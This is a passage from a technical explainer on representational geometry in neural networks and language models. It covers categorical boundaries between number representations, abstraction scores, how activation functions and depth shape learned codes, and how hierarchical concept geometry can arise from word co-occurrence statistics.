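The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as large as the average step elsewhere. The gains at 100 look much bigger, but there was more room for improvement. At 10, the logarithms alone reached a correlation of 0.92 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct's best layer, so the extra term could add at most 0.08.

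The last column comes from asking the models whether a number had one digit or two. Cacioli treats the failures as evidence that a model's activations can contain the boundary even when the model can't report it. The question format may instead have caused some of the failures, since Mistral strongly favoured one answer position regardless of the number.

Cacioli also tested whether the boundary affects behaviour by shifting Llama-3-8B-Instruct's activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers. This changed the model's confidence about which of two numbers was larger by 0.621 at layer 5, but by only 0.018 at layer 16, where the warping was stronger. The two layers are not perfectly comparable, because the size of the shift depended on the weights of a separate probe at each layer. The effect of shifts in random directions also fell, from 0.009 to 0.002, but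 the effect of the category direction fell much more. The layer with the clearest boundary may therefore not be the one that matters most for the answer.

### A learned category or the form of the input?

Cacioli concludes that the form of the numbers is enough to produce the warping, without explicit knowledge of a category. The extra term did not help at 15, where the number of digits stays the same, and helped only slightly at 150. It also did not help at the boundary between cold and hot temperatures, although the models presumably know those words. Made-up words that stood for ordered positions produced only a weak effect. The warping was about the same in the base version of Llama as in the version trained to follow instructions.

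Llama is a problem for the strongest version of this conclusion. Its tokeniser turns both "9" and "10" into single tokens, so the network receives two arbitrary identifiers that don't indicate how many digits each number has. Any systematic difference between one-digit and two-digit numbers must therefore come from training. Using the base model does not rule out an effect of training, because that model has already learned from a huge amount of text. But Llama need not have learned a category of two-digit numbers, since people may use the numbers from 10 to 20 in different contexts from those between 4 and 9.

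In the other models, the number of tokens changes at 10, so the form of the input is a plausible cause, but the first digit changes there too. The numbers from 10 to 19 and from 100 to 130 all begin with 1, as do all those in the tests around 15 and 150. Comparing numbers just below and just above 200 would separate the two explanations, because the first digit changes there but the number of digits does not.

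The temperature test is also weaker than it looks. Hot and cold have no sharp boundary, and the temperatures ran from −20 to 100, so changes in sign and number of digits could have hidden a small effect.

A comparison with an untrained network would help more, because a large gap between classes can exist before a network has learned any labels. In *Learning-induced categorical perception in a neural network model*, Thériault, Pérez-Gay and colleagues (2018) first trained a small network to reproduce its inputs, then trained it to sort them into two classes. When most features differed between the classes, the network already kept them well apart after the first stage, and learning the classes changed the distances little. When fewer features differed, learning the classes generally pulled them further apart and drew members of each class together.

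For numbers, researchers could run the same sentences through copies of the models with random weights. If the form of the input is enough to cause warping, the untrained models that split numbers into digits should show some. Llama should show none at 10 before training.

### Moving the boundary

The most direct test of learned categorical perception is to change the labels and keep the images. Researchers could train two copies of a network on the same series of images morphing from wolf to dog, with the boundary 40 per cent of the way along for one copy and 60 per cent for the other. If learning the category causes the peak in distance between neighbouring images, the peak should move with the boundary. If the peak doesn't move, the images are the likelier cause.

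The Fisher argument also predicts that a noisy network that estimates the class probabilities well will be most sensitive near the boundary. Equal sensitivity across the series would count against the argument if the network's total sensitivity was limited. The argument is consistent with equal sensitivity in a noiseless network, and with a peak slightly inside the more variable class.

The key test of neural collapse is whether activations for new images also gather around their class means. In language models, by contrast, activations within a category should still vary wherever context helps to choose between its members. A model that made those choices well from identical vectors would contradict Abrahao's proof, but a weak relationship between spread and information in other models would only limit how much of the variation the proof explains. These distance measurements don't show whether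 the same direction separates the classes in a new context.

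## When a category keeps the same direction across contexts

Two classes can lie far apart in every context and yet differ along a new direction each time. Suppose a network sees squares and circles, some red and some blue. Researchers take the average activation vector for each of the four combinations, then subtract circle from square within each colour:

u_red = mean(red square) − mean(red circle)

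u_blue = mean(blue square) − mean(blue circle)

The abstraction score for shape is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

α = (u_red · u_blue) / (|u_red| |u_blue|)

The parallelism score is the cosine of the angle between the directions in which a change of category moves the activations in two contexts. For shapes in two colours, a score of 1 means that changing a circle into a square moves the activations in the same direction for both colours. A score of 0 means the two directions are at right angles, and −1 means they are opposite. With more than two contexts, researchers average the cosine over all pairs.

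### Separable shapes with a score of zero

Here are two ways to represent the four combinations.

| Input | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | (1, 1) | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| Red circle | (0, 1) | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
| Blue square | (1, 0) | (0, 0, 1, 0) |
| Blue circle | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 1) |

In code A, both shape directions are (1, 0), so the score is 1. Code B has a separate unit for each combination. Its shape directions are (1, −1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, −1), so the score is 0. Code B still separates the shapes perfectly, because weights of 1, −1, 1 and −1 give 1 for every square and −1 for every circle.

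The codes differ when a probe is trained only on red items. In code A, the probe also works on blue items without any change, but in code B it learns the weights (1, −1, 0, 0) and gives 0 for both blue shapes.

Real activations vary around their averages. If this variation is roughly normal, Yang, Saxe and Latham, in *How are linear representations learned?*, show that a probe trained on red items makes errors on blue ones at a rate of about

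error ≈ Φ(−α |u_blue| / 2σ)

where Φ is the normal probability used earlier for GELU, and σ is the spread of each blue shape along the probe's direction. If the blue averages are four standard deviations apart, the error is 2 per cent at a score of 1, 16 per cent at 0.5 and 50 per cent at 0. At −0.5 it is 84 per cent, because the probe mostly gives the opposite answer. A modest score can be enough if the classes are far apart. At ten standard deviations, a score of 0.4 also gives an error of 2 per cent.

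The formula assumes that researchers first centre the blue items on the midpoint between the two blue averages. Without this step, a probe can fail even when the score is perfect. Suppose one unit's activation is 0 for red circles, 1 for red squares, 2 for blue circles and 3 for blue squares. The score is 1, but a probe that learns a threshold of 0.5 from the red items will label every blue item a square.

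Cross-condition generalisation, a classifier's accuracy on conditions left out of its training, can reveal this failure if the classifier keeps its threshold. *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) divided eight conditions into two groups of four, trained a classifier on three conditions from each group, and tested it on the remaining two. It averaged the accuracy over all 16 ways of choosing the two held-out conditions.

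### How ReLU and tanh units learn a class

The activation function affects the kind of code a network learns. In *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry*, Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024) trained small networks on four clusters of inputs with randomly placed centres. Two clusters had one label and two had the other, as if poodles and greyhounds were labelled "dog" and tabbies and Siamese were labelled "cat".

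The networks had one hidden layer, and the researchers fixed the output weights at 1 or −1. Apart from the learning rate, each step of training changes a hidden unit's weights by

Δw = Σ εᵢ f′(w·xᵢ) xᵢ

The sum runs over the training examples xᵢ. The factor εᵢ is the network's error on xᵢ multiplied by the unit's output weight, and f′ is the slope of the activation function at the unit's current weighted sum. Each example therefore moves the weights towards or away from itself, and the slope scales the size of that move.

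Suppose a unit that supports the answer "dog" happens to start with a sum of 1 for poodles and −0.5 for greyhounds.

| Activation function | Slope for poodles | Slope for greyhounds |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1 | 0 |
| tanh | 0.42 | 0.79 |

With ReLU, only the poodles change the unit's weights, so the unit becomes more selective for poodles and other units come to respond to greyhounds. With tanh, the greyhounds change the weights almost twice as much as the poodles do, and the poodles' effect shrinks further as their sum grows. The unit therefore comes to respond to both breeds.

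Tanh networks had higher abstraction scores and better cross-condition generalisation than ReLU networks, though both represented the trained label clearly. During training, groupings that were not labelled became easier to decode from the ReLU networks and harder to decode from the tanh networks. Part of the tanh networks' abstraction score therefore came from discarding differences within each class, which would be a disadvantage if a later task required telling poodles from greyhounds.

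Tanh differs from ReLU in two ways that could explain the result. It levels off at both ends, and it is nearly a straight line around zero. Alleman and colleagues tested the two properties separately. A ReLU that levelled off at 1 produced almost the same results as tanh, while shifting ReLU to make it straight around zero had only a modest effect. Levelling off at both ends therefore seems to matter more.

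Neither tanh nor ReLU networks scored high when the labels were an exclusive-or of the input properties. With enough noise in the training inputs, tanh networks abruptly began to behave like ReLU networks. But the difference between the two types persisted in networks with five or ten hidden layers and in image classifiers, although its size varied.

### When ReLU networks also reach a score of 1

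Wang, Johnston and Fusi (2025), in *A mathematical theory for understanding when abstract representations emerge in neural networks*, prove that ReLU networks can reach a perfect score too. Their network has one hidden layer and a separate output for each label, such as one for shape and one for colour. It minimises the squared error plus a small penalty on large weights. Every solution with the lowest possible loss has an abstraction score of 1, provided that

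- each combination of labels is equally common, and
- the inputs are either unrelated to one another or organised at least as strongly by the labels as by anything else.

For tanh and similar functions, the proof gives the same result as the hidden layer becomes infinitely wide.

In the best ReLU solution, each active unit responds to one value of one label, for example squares of either colour. All red squares produce the same activations, as in neural collapse, but the averages for the four combinations lie at the corners of a square. If these averages were all equally far apart, the score would be 0, as in code B. Separate labels for "red" and "square" favour code A, while a single label for "red square" favours code B. The latter fits the almost even spacing that Zhao and colleagues found when each combination had its own label.

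Wang and colleagues also trained ReLU networks in the ordinary way and reached scores close to 1, so ReLU alone cannot explain the lower scores in the earlier study. Most networks in that study had fixed output weights and noisy inputs, either of which could have contributed to the lower scores. In a version with two labels, for example, about half the ReLU units had fixed connections to both outputs, and these units came to respond mainly to one of the four clusters.

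### A law for the final score

Yang and colleagues calculated how the score changes throughout training in a simpler network without activation functions. They begin by dividing the average vector for each combination into four parts:

mean(s, c) = M + sS + cC + scI

Here s is 1 for squares and −1 for circles, and c is 1 for red and −1 for blue. M is the overall average, S is the effect of shape, C is the effect of colour, and I is their interaction, the part that depends on the combination. The shape direction is 2(S + I) for red items and 2(S − I) for blue ones. If S and I are at right angles, the score is

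α = (1 − ν) / (1 + ν), with ν = |I|² / |S|²

The researchers call the interaction "noise" because it lowers the score, although it is systematic. ν is 0 in code A and 1 in code B.

The inputs have a noise ratio ν_x, and the targets, which are the outputs the network should produce, have a ratio ν_y. The model has one hidden layer and uses squared error with a penalty on large output weights. The output weights are always the best ones for the current hidden layer. Under these assumptions, shape and interaction grow separately. If λ is the strength of either component in the hidden layer, and λ_x and λ_y are its strengths in the inputs and targets, then

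dλ/dt = 2γ λ λ_x λ_y / (1 + γλ)²

where a larger γ means a weaker penalty. The final score follows from two stages of training:

1. While λ is small, the denominator is close to 1, and each component grows exponentially at a rate proportional to λ_x λ_y. If this product is larger for shape than for the interaction, shape pulls far ahead and the score rises.
2. Once λ is large, its growth slows to about 2λ_x λ_y / (γλ). This makes λ² proportional to λ_x λ_y multiplied by time, so the ratio of interaction to shape approaches √(ν_x ν_y).

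The final score is therefore

α = (1 − r) / (1 + r), with r = √(ν_x ν_y)

For example, if ν_x is 0.5 and ν_y is 0.08, then r is 0.2 and the final score is 0.67, which is between the raw inputs' score of 0.33 and the targets' score of 0.85. Separate labels for shape and colour have no interaction, so ν_y is 0 and the final score is 1 whatever the inputs. If each combination of shape and colour has its own label, ν_y is 1 and the final score is only 0.17.

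The exponential stage can also temporarily push the score above its final value. Smaller starting weights prolong this stage, so the peak comes closer to 1 and lasts longer. A network that stops training near the peak would look more abstract than the law for the final score predicts. Small image networks behaved similarly, and their peaks were lower when training began from larger weights.

### Depth

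In a network with L hidden layers and no activation functions, the final score of the last hidden layer has the same form, but with

r = ν_x^(1/(L+1)) × ν_y^(L/(L+1))

This assumes that all layers amplify a given component equally. With the same noise ratios as before, the final score rises towards the targets' score.

| Hidden layers | Final score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 5 | 0.80 |
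| 10 | 0.83 |
| Infinitely many | 0.85 |

Depth helps here because the targets are more abstract than the inputs. If the inputs were more abstract, extra layers would lower the score.

Yang and colleagues tested the prediction on computer-generated images of red and blue cubes and spheres with varied sizes, orientations and backgrounds. They trained image networks with two, four, six or eight blocks, 20 times each. Deeper networks had higher final scores, and in the eight-block network the score rose from earlier to later layers.

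They found a similar pattern in recordings from macaques. Their four categories were boats, tables, fruits and animals, which differ in whether they are natural and whether they have limbs (or legs, for tables). The abstraction scores for both properties were about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in V4, an earlier visual area. However, each combination of properties had only one category, so the scores may partly reflect other similarities, such as those between tables and animals.

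The theory changes with the activation function. For very wide networks with one hidden layer, the linear law remains a good approximation with erf, an S-shaped function similar to tanh. With ReLU, the inputs matter more and the targets less. Even with separate labels for shape and colour, a ReLU network reaches a score of 1 only if ν_x is at most 1. For larger ν_x, the score falls, approaching −1 as the interaction dominates the inputs.

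This limit matches the condition in Wang and colleagues' proof, since completely unrelated inputs have a ν_x of 1. The random clusters in Alleman and colleagues' experiment are also close to this limit, where small departures from the ideal conditions might matter most for ReLU.

### Weighted sums and activations

Yang and colleagues also prove that, in their wide-network model, applying erf, ReLU or leaky ReLU to the weighted sums cannot raise a positive abstraction score. Usually the score falls. They call this the attenuation law. Leaky ReLU is a version of ReLU that shrinks negative sums toward zero instead of setting them to zero.

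ReLU can lower the score by removing a unit's response to shape in one colour. Suppose a unit's sum is s + 2c, which gives 3 for red squares, 1 for red circles, −1 for blue squares and −3 for blue circles. Shape changes the sum by 2 in either colour, but after ReLU the four values are 3, 1, 0 and 0, so the unit distinguishes shapes only among red items. Other units distinguish them only among blue items, so the two shape directions share fewer units. In a very wide layer whose units mix shape and colour in random, normally distributed amounts, ReLU lowers a perfect score to 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47.

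The law need not hold for a particular trained network. In the optimal solution that Wang and colleagues describe, the active units never have negative sums, so ReLU leaves the score at 1. ReLU could even raise the score by silencing a unit that carried only the interaction.

To test the idea in large models, Yang and colleagues removed GELU from one MLP layer at a time, so that layer's units passed on their weighted sums unchanged. In DINOv3, a 24-block image model from Meta, they measured the score for shape at the output of each altered block. The score rose or stayed the same in every block.

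The language test used the final block of Gemma 4 E2B, a small open model from Google, and 18 pairs of languages. For each pair, the researchers collected 80 translations, such as "man" and "hombre", and subtracted one word's vector from the other's. The score was the average cosine between these differences. The researchers also used 40 of the translations to train a probe to tell the two languages apart, then tested it on the other 40.

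| Measure in Gemma 4 | Original | Altered | Language pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average abstraction score | 0.207 | 0.242 | Rose in all 18 |
| Average probe accuracy | 94.4% | 95.3% | Rose or stayed the same in 17 |

The exception was French and Spanish, where accuracy fell from 85.0 to 83.8 per cent. The original probe was already accurate despite the low average cosine of 0.207, partly because this score compares individual words instead of averages. That value means the shared component makes up about 45 per cent of each difference vector's length, if the rest of the vector is unrelated from word to word. Training on 40 translations cancels much of the unrelated part.

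The results fit the attenuation law but test it only indirectly, because the researchers measured the residual stream, which also contains the output of earlier layers and the attention heads. Changing GELU also alters what the MLP layer adds to that stream. Measuring the score in an MLP layer's sums and activations, without changing the model, would be a more direct test. The researchers could also remove the layer's output. If that raised the score as much as changing GELU did, GELU's curve would be a less likely explanation.

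### Training on many tasks

The theories so far assume that the training labels name the concepts directly. Johnston and Fusi (2023) used less direct labels in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*. They described each input by five hidden variables, comparable to the colour and shape of a berry, and scrambled these into a code with nearly 200 dimensions. When a classifier was trained on this code with one half of the range of values, it did much worse on the other half.

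They then trained networks on several yes-or-no tasks at once. Each task split the inputs into two groups according to a randomly weighted sum of all five variables, so no task depended on one variable alone. To measure abstraction, they trained a linear classifier on a new task using half the range of values and tested it on the other half. They also ran a stricter version of this test, using a linear regression to predict a variable's exact value.

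When trained on one task, the network kept little more than the answer to that task. Accuracy on the classification test passed 90 per cent with eight tasks, and the regression explained more than 80 per cent of the variation with nine. Adding tasks helped because their answers all depend on only five variables, and a code that represents those variables along consistent directions can serve all the tasks at once.

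Making one answer much more common than the other hardly changed these numbers. When each task applied only to part of the range, the networks needed 14 tasks to pass both marks. When each training example gave the answer to only one task, they needed 11 tasks for classification and 14 for regression.

The result depends on the tasks sharing this structure. The researchers also created tasks by dividing the range of values into a grid and assigning each cell to "yes" or "no" at random. Networks trained only on these grid tasks did not recover the five variables in an abstract form. But when training included 15 of the original tasks, the code remained strongly abstract even with more than 45 grid tasks.

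The method also worked on pictures of chairs and simple shapes after a pretrained image network had processed them. For chairs left out of training, however, the codes passed only the easier classification test. Johnston and Fusi suggest that the inputs may need to be linearly separable already, because the most tangled inputs they tried gave weaker results.

In *Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks*, Ito, Klinger and colleagues (2022) found a related benefit from learning parts of a task first. The full task combined one logical, one sensory and one motor rule, giving 64 possible combinations. Pretraining on one or two rules at a time raised the abstraction score, which correlated closely with accuracy on the full task during pretraining. More training could have raised both, so the correlation does not show that greater abstraction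 caused the improvement. Practice on single rules alone raised accuracy on the full task only from 23 to 32 per cent, where guessing gives 25 per cent.

### Beyond two concepts and a symmetric design

The law for the final score assumes two concepts with two values each, equally common combinations, and effects of shape, colour and interaction at right angles to one another. Each assumption matters:

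- If the interaction I points the same way as S and is half as long, the two shape directions are 3S and S. They are perfectly parallel, so the score is 1, but the formula with ν = 0.25 gives 0.6.
- If most red items are squares, a network can partly predict shape from colour. Shape and colour then no longer grow separately, and a probe for shape may partly detect colour.
- With a third concept, such as size, the shape direction may depend on colour, size or both, so a single noise ratio is not enough. Wang and colleagues' proof covers any number of two-valued labels, but it still requires balanced combinations.

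The assumption about output weights is less restrictive. In simulations by Yang and colleagues, ordinary training gave a different score early but a similar one later. Next-word prediction is a harder case because its targets are samples of text instead of clean labels, and their noise ratio may be substantial.

Directions in language models often transfer only partially across contexts. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) examines probes that separate true statements from false ones. When the prompt included an instruction to judge truth, some probes trained on arithmetic transferred almost perfectly to several other tasks, and better than without the instruction. But truth directions still failed to transfer to harder tasks, so a direction found with one prompt and one type of statement may not represent truth in general.

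Patching activations from one context into another can show whether a model uses the directions those contexts share. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) identified a small set of directions that carried a concept, then copied the activations along them from one context into another where the model had received corrupted information. This restored performance almost as well as copying from the same context, and much better than copying along random directions.

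*Do You CARE to Generalize?* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why a concept's direction may fail to transfer. The probe may have learned something that accompanies the concept in training, or the model may encode the concept differently in each context. Forcing the probe to use one direction everywhere helps only with the first problem. The paper's method finds a shared direction and adds a separate correction for each context, much like S and I in the shape example. The method recovered both parts in a test where the researchers knew the true structure.

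## How hierarchies of categories arise from the training data

Any shape can come in any colour, but many everyday categories are nested. Every owl is a bird, and every bird is an animal. The arrangement of activations in trained networks often reflects this nesting, which might result from a special mechanism for hierarchies or from simple statistics of the training data.

### A hierarchy of four words

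Suppose a network has to represent the words for two animals and two plants. Each word has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the other word in its category and 0.1 with the words in the other category.

| | Canary | Salmon | Oak | Rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Salmon | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Oak | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Rose | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

An eigenvector of this table is a pattern of four numbers, one for each word, that keeps its proportions when multiplied by the table. Its eigenvalue is the factor by which the multiplication scales it. The pattern (1, 1, −1, −1) separates animals from plants. For "canary", the multiplication gives 1 + 0.5 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 1.3, and the numbers for the other words are also scaled by 1.3. The pattern (1, −1, 0, 0), which separates the canary from the salmon, has an eigenvalue of only 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, as does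 the one that separates the oak from the rose. The fourth pattern, (1, 1, 1, 1), has an eigenvalue of 1.7 but doesn't separate any of the words, because it gives them all the same number.

The division between animals and plants therefore accounts for more of the table than either of the narrower divisions. A representation that can encode only one contrast reproduces the table best by placing the animals at one point and the plants at another. If siblings have similarity p and items on different branches have similarity q, the eigenvalues are 1 + p − 2q for the broad division and 1 − p for the narrow ones. The broad division is stronger whenever p is greater than q, and this result follows from the similarities alone, without involving a network.

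### Broad categories first

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, showed how the strength of such patterns can determine the order in which a network learns them. Their network receives an item, such as a canary, and predicts its properties, such as "can fly". It has one hidden layer and no activation functions:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

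A single weight matrix could compute the same function, so the hidden layer changes only how the network learns. The training data consist of several patterns, each linking a group of items to a group of properties with a strength s, called its singular value. If the similarities in the table come from comparing the items' properties, then with suitable scaling s is the square root of the eigenvalue. s is then about 1.14 for the division between animals and plants and 0.71 for the narrower divisions.

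Saxe and colleagues assumed small random starting weights and uncorrelated inputs. The amount a of each pattern that the network has learned then follows

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where τ is a time scale that is longer for lower learning rates. Growth is proportional to a because each weight matrix scales the updates to the other. Learning is very slow at first, then speeds up and levels off at s, which produces stage-like curves. (The early rise of the abstraction score in the last section has a similar cause.) If a pattern starts at a small value ε, the time it takes to come within ε of s is

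t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

With a single weight matrix, the equation is τ da/dt = s − a, and the time is τ ln(s/ε). For ε = 0.001, the four-word example gives the following times.

| Network | Animals against plants | Canary against salmon |
|---|---|---|
| Two weight matrices | 6.2τ | 9.3τ |
| One weight matrix | 7.0τ | 6.6τ |

The network with a hidden layer learns the broad division well before the narrow one, while the network without one learns them at nearly the same time. Saxe and colleagues also analysed data from a simulated evolutionary tree, in which properties pass down the branches with a small chance of changing. They found that broader divisions had larger singular values. The resulting order of learning resembled that in earlier simulations of a network with activation functions, which first separated animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual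 items.

Learning in stages can cause temporary mistakes. In the four-word example, only the canary can fly. For the salmon, the pattern common to all the words contributes 0.25 to "can fly", the animal pattern contributes another 0.25, and the pattern separating the canary from the salmon contributes −0.5. When the network has learned the first two patterns but not the third, its prediction that a salmon can fly is about 0.5, and it returns to 0 as the network learns the third. A network with a single weight matrix does not make this temporary error.

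A network can learn intermediate categories before broader ones. Take eight items, with two kinds each of birds, fish, trees and flowers. Suppose each item has a similarity of 0.6 with the other member of its category, −0.3 with each of the two members of the neighbouring category and 0 with everything in the other branch. The distinction between animals and plants then has an eigenvalue of 1 + 0.6 − 0.6 = 1.0, while the distinction between birds and fish has one of 1 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.2, so the network learns the middle level first. Saxe and colleagues suggest that this kind of structure may explain why people often find "bird" easier to learn and use than "animal" or "robin".

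A category can also be too faint to learn. Suppose that K items in a data set of N items tend to share L of its M properties. Each of these properties occurs with probability p inside the category and q elsewhere. In the limit that Saxe and colleagues analysed, the network learns the category only if

(p − q)² / (q(1 − q)) × KL / √(NM) > 1

If the first factor is 1, a category of 40 items and 40 properties in a dataset of 1,000 items and 1,600 properties scores 1.26, just above the threshold.

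### Hierarchy as refinements at right angles

Language models learn from text instead of lists of properties. In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024) studied the last step of a model's calculation, where it scores each possible next token. The score, called a logit, is the dot product of the model's final vector with that token's unembedding, a vector the model learned in training.

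Park and colleagues define a category's vector by the effect of adding it to the model's final vector. Adding the vector for "animal", for example, should make animal words more likely without changing the odds of "dog" against "cat". They prove that if such a vector ℓ exists, then in suitable coordinates its dot product is |ℓ|² with the vector of every animal word and 0 with the vector of every other word.

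The geometry of a hierarchy follows most easily if each category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. Every bird word is also an animal word, so the dot product of ℓ_animal with ℓ_bird is |ℓ_animal|² too. This gives

ℓ_animal · (ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal) = 0

The vector for birds is therefore the vector for animals plus a vector at right angles to it that represents what distinguishes birds from other animals. For example, "animal" could be (1, 0, 0), "bird" (1, 1, 0) and "owl" (1, 1, 1). Alternatives such as mammals, birds and fish form the corners of a polytope (a flat-sided shape), in this case a triangle. Moving from one corner to another changes the kind of animal but keeps the part of the vector that all animals share.

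They tested this account in the language model Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words from general to specific. They first whitened the unembeddings, rescaling them to vary equally in every direction, and then estimated each category's vector from 70 per cent of its words. On a scale where members should score 1 and other words 0, the remaining members averaged close to 1 and random words close to 0. The cosine between a parent category's vector and its child's refinement was also close to 0.

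In another test, Park and colleagues added the direction from "plant" to "animal" to the model's final vector. This raised the logits of animal words relative to plant words by 5.1 on average, but changed the logits of reptile words relative to mammal words by an average of only −0.06. The second change had a standard deviation of 1.2, so some pairs of words shifted noticeably. As Park and colleagues point out, these changes do not depend on the text the model is reading. The test checks the geometry of the unembeddings and provides little evidence about how the layers process a sentence.

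### Right angles for nonsense categories

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that this geometry appears almost everywhere. Similar right angles and polytopes appeared when parts of the analysis were repeated with categories of random objects, and with untrained unembeddings. The vectors for joy and sadness were also at right angles, though one might expect them to point in opposite directions. In Gemma's 2,048 dimensions, the cosine of two random vectors typically differs from zero by only about 0.02, and whitening tends to reduce the remaining correlations. The objection is strong for polytopes because almost any four points in such a space form the corners of a tetrahedron.

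The evidence is weaker for the right angle between a parent category's vector and the refinement its child adds. If ℓ_bird and ℓ_animal were unrelated vectors of equal length, the cosine between ℓ_animal and ℓ_bird − ℓ_animal would be −0.71. But the average over birds uses words that are also in the average over animals, and this overlap can bring the cosine to zero even for meaningless categories. Park and colleagues found this effect when they shuffled the vectors among the words.

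They then removed the guaranteed overlap by drawing a separate 70 per cent sample of words for each category. The cosine stayed near 0 for the real vectors but fell to about −0.2 for the shuffled vectors. If word vectors are at right angles and the parent has twice as many words as its child, the expected cosine is −0.3/√1.6, or about −0.24. The real vectors stay closer to 0 because a bird missing from the animal sample still resembles the animals in it. The right angles therefore reflect meaning, but similarities between words could produce them without any mechanism for hierarchy.

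### The same geometry from word counts

Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, trace these similarities to how often words occur near each other. For words i and j, they compare the probability of finding them together, Pᵢⱼ, with the probability expected by chance, PᵢPⱼ:

Mᵢⱼ = 2(Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

They assume that M depends only on the number of steps d between the words in the WordNet tree, apart from random variation, and that it is positive and falls with every step. In Wikipedia, the average M was close to 1.97e^(−1.24d), or about 0.57 for words one step apart and 0.17 for words two steps apart.

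Their theorems concern symmetrical trees, where swapping the two branches below any word leaves the table of M unchanged. Each eigenvector then either depends only on a word's level in the tree or contrasts the two branches below one word. The strongest eigenvector has the same sign for every word. Among the leading contrasts, those higher in the tree are at least as strong as those below them. This is because the table for a large subtree contains the table for a smaller one, and enlarging a symmetric table this way cannot lower its largest eigenvalue.

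In one example hierarchy, "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" divides into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" divides into "bird" and "fish". With the fitted curve, the contrast between plants and animals has an eigenvalue of 2.71. The contrasts between flower and tree and between bird and fish each have an eigenvalue of 1.80.

Nava and Wyart tested the theory on word2vec, a method from 2013 that gives each word one fixed vector based on its neighbours in text. They calculated the vectors directly from the eigenvectors of M instead of training them. They then sampled trees of 15 words and measured how well the leading eigenvectors of the theoretical similarities matched those of the actual vectors. Both the word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembeddings matched the theory much better than vectors shuffled among the words. Only 21 starting words had large enough trees. With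 seven-word trees, they could test 144 starting words, and most of these also matched the theory better than a control that shuffled words within each tree.

They also built artificial vectors from the fitted curve alone and repeated Park and colleagues' test for right angles. The cosines between parents and refinements were again near zero, although they varied more than Gemma's. Simple word statistics are therefore enough to roughly produce the pattern.

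### Do the layers add anything?

Nava and Wyart conclude that the geometry "need not reflect a hierarchy-specific functional mechanism". Their results support this, but not the stronger claim that a language model's layers contribute nothing to its hierarchies.

Word2vec has no stack of layers and does not adjust a word's vector to its sentence, so the geometry requires neither. But it is an imperfect example of learning without depth, because it scores a pair of words by multiplying two learned vectors. This gives its training much the same form as that of Saxe and colleagues' two matrices, and in both cases the multiplication makes strong patterns grow first.

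The comparison with Gemma is more limited because it uses unembeddings, which are fixed vectors for each token and don't change with the sentence the model reads. Nava and Wyart also tested activations from the middle layers of Gemma 2B and Llama-3.2-1B, where the match was still better than the controls but "much weaker". They gave the models only single words or short names, so the layers had little context to use.

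Even if the geometry were identical in both systems, co-occurrence could be sufficient to produce it in word2vec while layers and co-occurrence both contribute in Gemma. But the result does make the geometry weaker evidence for a layered mechanism. If the geometry had a 95 per cent chance of appearing with such a mechanism and a 90 per cent chance without one, observing it would multiply the odds in favour of the mechanism by only 1.06.

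Ambiguous words, which Nava and Wyart left out, would provide a better test. "Bat" is an animal in a sentence about caves and a piece of equipment in one about cricket. If the middle layers move "bat" towards the right branch in each sentence, they are doing something that a fixed vector for the word cannot. Researchers could then patch the activation from one sentence into the other to see whether later layers use the difference.

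### How layers change the geometry

In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026) look for hierarchy between layers by fitting a linear map from a concept's representation at an earlier layer to its broader category's representation at a later layer. Their method can handle names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth", which the layers have to combine first, as in the study of athletes. But a successful map is not enough to show that layers build the hierarchy, because earlier researchers found similar maps in word2vec-type embeddings, as Nava and Wyart note.

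There is better evidence that layers change the relations between words. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (Hu, Niu and Varma, 2026) compared how about 300 words are arranged in different language models and in fixed word embeddings. The arrangements in the language models were much more similar to one another than to those in the embeddings, and the gap widened in later layers. Pairwise co-occurrence therefore does not fully explain the arrangement in later layers, though more complex statistics of the text might. The study did not test whether hierarchies in particular changed.

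Hu and colleagues also measured how the representations of about 1,000 words shifted when a neutral prompt was replaced with one about the words' category, the feelings associated with them or another aspect of their meaning. The leading direction explained only 7 to 15 per cent of the variance in these shifts. Abstract words tended to shift in less typical directions than concrete ones. Different models shared structure in these shifts, since the pattern in one model helped predict how words left out of the fitting shifted in another.

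The effect of depth also differs between kinds of network. In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) fitted a simple region to each concept's activations and measured how well it excluded other concepts. Separation rose towards the final layers of several image networks but generally fell with depth for word concepts in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Many of these word concepts were repeated occurrences of the same token, so separation may have fallen because later layers replace information about the current word with information about the next one. Most image concepts were barely separated on average, so the rise in the final layers is modest evidence.

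Tang and colleagues also followed the training of CLIP, a model that learns to match images with captions. Between the tenth pass through the data and the end of training, the activations for each concept spread over a wider range of directions in blocks 2 to 8. In the final block the range narrowed, and the activations' maximum cosine distance from the concept's central direction fell from about 0.61 to 0.28.

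## What attention heads reveal about categories

A transformer needs information from the other words in a sentence to tell whether "bat" means the animal or the club, and only attention heads can carry that information between words. Some heads also select positions by category, for example by picking out the one fruit in a list.

### Queries, keys and values

If q is the query at the current position and kᵢ is the key at position i, a head gives position i the weight

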